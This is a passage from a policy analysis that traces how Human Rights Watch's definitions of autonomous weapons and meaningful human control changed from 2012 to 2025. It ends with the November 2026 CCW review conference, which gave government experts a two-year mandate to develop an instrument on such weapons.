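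The memorandum is less clear about whether a good override amounts to control. It argues that commanders and operators could face direct liability because they "would choose when weapons fire on targets". An operator who can only override attacks does not choose when the weapon fires, so this passage seems to require a human command. Elsewhere it describes control as the power to determine when to use force, along with the potential to intervene if a weapon malfunctions or is hacked. The aircraft with a ten-minute countdown and a sharp picture was clearly outside the ban in 2012, but its status was uncertain by 2016.

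The memorandum's only remaining reference to the loop is outside the definition, in a warning about weapons that select and engage targets "without a human in the loop".

### A ban or a duty

In the 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch says that a ban on fully autonomous weapons "amounts to" a requirement of meaningful human control. Its 2018 report on the Martens Clause repeats the point more firmly, calling a requirement of such control "effectively equivalent to a ban on weapons that lack such control". The report uses the 2016 definition, which contains no loop terms, and only the word "meaningful" still reflects the limited-supervision rule.

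A duty to keep control and a ban on production are equivalent for a weapon that nobody could ever control properly, such as one that allows only half a second for an override. They differ when control depends on staffing, as with the 25 aircraft that overwhelm one operator but not two. An army that assigns only one operator breaks the duty to keep control, but applying a ban on production also requires deciding whether the factory did wrong.

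Treating a ban and a requirement for human control as equivalent was politically attractive because it implied that every state calling for human control also supported the ban, even unknowingly. According to Human Rights Watch, 26 states supported a preemptive ban by July 2018, whereas almost every state that spoke at that April's CCW meeting had stressed the need for human control. But a government can praise human control and mean something weak by it, as Israel did if it thought that careful design and testing were enough.

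The campaign itself treated the meaning of acceptable human control as unsettled. Speaking for the coalition in April 2018, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told the delegates that they had to agree on "what constitutes acceptable human control" and prohibit weapons that fell short of it (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Like the 2012 rule, this proposal relied on a line between enough control and too little, which other people still had to draw.

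### Defining the weapons by their sensors

Docherty, who led the work on "Losing Humanity", was also the lead author of *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a 61-page report released on 28 April 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *'Killer Robots' Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025). *A Hazard to Human Rights* drops the word "fully" and covers all "autonomous weapons systems", which "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". This definition does not use the loop terms or mention how much a human supervises.

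Supervision now matters at a later stage, when states decide what to do with a weapon in the class. Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty with three main obligations:

- States would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in war and in policing.
- They would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and all those that target people.
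- They would regulate every other autonomous weapon so that humans keep meaningful control when using it.

This deals with several problems that the 2012 scheme left open. A weapon that two operators can control but one cannot does not inherently lack human control, so it falls under regulation. Manufacturers can build it, but the army has to staff it properly. Human Rights Watch also no longer has to apply the doubtful label "automatic" to missile defences. It lists Iron Dome, the Phalanx and loitering munitions as existing weapons with varying degrees of autonomy, whose targets, duration and area of operation have been limited. It recommends a treaty that prohibits some weapons and regulates others, and no longer calls the prohibition preemptive.

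The prohibition on targeting people departs furthest from the loop categories. It would cover a sentry gun that recognises people by their heat and fires unless an operator stops it, even if the operator had ten minutes to decide and perfect pictures. Human Rights Watch still objects that the software may mistake a farmer for an infiltrator, but it also argues that reducing a person to a profile of weight, heat or sound is "digital dehumanization", which would be wrong even if the software identified the person correctly. A reader of Carpenter's blog post had urged a similar argument on the day "Losing Humanity" came out.

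One sentence in the 2025 report, which states that autonomous weapons fire "without approval of or review by a human operator", doesn't fit the definition well. An operator who watches a ten-minute countdown does review the attack, so on a literal reading her aircraft would not be an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch can't have intended that, because it includes the operator's ability to intervene among the things that regulation should secure. Like page 44 of "Losing Humanity", the sentence probably describes the worst weapons in the class as if they were the whole class.

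### What the new standard catches

The table applies the wording from three different years to weapons in the earlier examples. The 2012 entries use the definition on page 2, and the entries for later years are inferences from the general standards.

| Weapon | Banned in 2012 wording? | Banned in 2016 wording? | Banned in 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with half a second to override | Yes | Yes | Yes |
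| Aircraft with ten minutes to override and a sharp picture | No | Unclear | No, but subject to regulation |
| Aircraft whose operator approves sixty requests an hour at a glance | No | Probably | Probably not, but using it this way breaches the general duty |
| Sentry gun that shoots people unless an operator with ample time stops it | No | Unclear | Yes, because it targets people |
| Harpy | Yes as written, though Human Rights Watch thought otherwise | Probably | Depends on the limits set before launch |

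Meaningful control improves most clearly on "Losing Humanity" by ruling out nominal approval, which the report's wording on page 2 allowed. Whether a person approves an attack or can override it, the test is whether she had a real chance to judge. This test follows the report's broader wording on page 46 and is now the main one.

The sensor definition partly undoes that gain. An approval is a human input, so an aircraft that waits for one arguably does not select and engage targets on the basis of sensors alone. That leaves careless approvals to the general duty, which can cover them because it applies to the use of force and not to a type of weapon. Human Rights Watch says it chose this form to close unexpected loopholes. The duty could even cover the alleged 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets.

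None of the versions supplies a threshold. In 2016 Human Rights Watch thought states would still need "a clear and shared definition" before the standard was useful. It quoted the Czech government's remark that the challenge was to establish what meaningful human control "would entail". By then at least 28 states had mentioned human control in CCW statements, so the phrase had spread much faster than agreement on what it meant.

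The 2025 report comes closest to an answer. Human Rights Watch divides control into decision-making components, such as whether the operator understands how the system works; technological ones, including predictability and the ability to intervene; and operational ones, such as limits on area, time and types of target. A regulator can check most of these. The list also includes limits set in advance, which Thurnher had wanted counted and the 2012 definitions left out.

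But Human Rights Watch describes the components only as "intersecting". The report does not explain how much of each a weapon needs, or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Mantis, whose operator has a few seconds at most to override it, would pass if tight limits on targets and area can compensate for a poor override. If every component is essential, it would fail, along with nearly every gun that shoots at incoming shells.

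A single numerical limit would not suit every weapon, but states have sometimes agreed on a limit for a particular type. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, which the Human Rights Watch memorandum cites, bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A protocol could similarly limit how long a loitering munition may search without contact with its operator, even if nobody can say in general how much control is meaningful.

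### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States might have settled the threshold at the CCW, which holds a review conference every five years. The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want. Its December 2021 conference failed to open negotiations. It agreed instead to spend ten days in 2022 considering "possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). *Killer Robots* blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the failure.

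From 2024, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Agence France-Presse counted 128 countries supporting the text.

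An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises the weapons as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" means the definition depends on what the machine is able to do, like the 2012 definition of an out-of-the-loop weapon. An on-the-loop aircraft also meets the 2025 definition, because it attacks if its operator does nothing. The draft therefore groups well-supervised and badly supervised weapons together, as Human Rights Watch did in 2025, and leaves the quality of control to later paragraphs.

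Those paragraphs require "human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States and Israel preferred, with "control", the word Human Rights Watch wanted. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July 2026 draft, praises four measures for putting this requirement into practice. It does not specify whether any of them obliges states to let an operator intervene in an attack or deactivate the weapon. The safeguards it describes mostly apply before an attack. The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it calls for realistic testing and for predictable, reliable functions.

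The ICRC also identifies two gaps in the July draft. The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, which are half of what Human Rights Watch wants to ban. It also dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The committee gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that attacks only tanks and radars is much less likely to hit a civilian object in this way, with or without human supervision.

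Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Their statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), keeps the sensor definition. The weapons did not exist yet when the 2012 campaign opposed them, but the statement quotes an Amnesty official who said they were "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

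Support for negotiations was broad, though the counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. On the opening day, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that at least 50 states, including Brazil, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Mexico, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel had indicated that they would oppose binding rules, and the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

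Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to the Associated Press account in NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The talks ran through the night into 21 November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either, while more than 100 states favoured a treaty. Ukraine, whose army relies heavily on drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

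The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Some delegations had objected to a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

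Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticised the agreement for failing to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advances, Yeni Şafak reports. Before the conference, she had called time-bound treaty negotiations the only credible response. The mandate ends after two years, but states can conclude it with a non-binding text.

Human Rights Watch had already argued for moving negotiations out of the CCW. After the failure in 2021, it pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated independently, and in its 2025 report it asked for negotiations in a forum that decides by vote. States that negotiate outside the CCW can adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but they cannot make either country join. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, although WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying the mines and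 reduced its stockpile.
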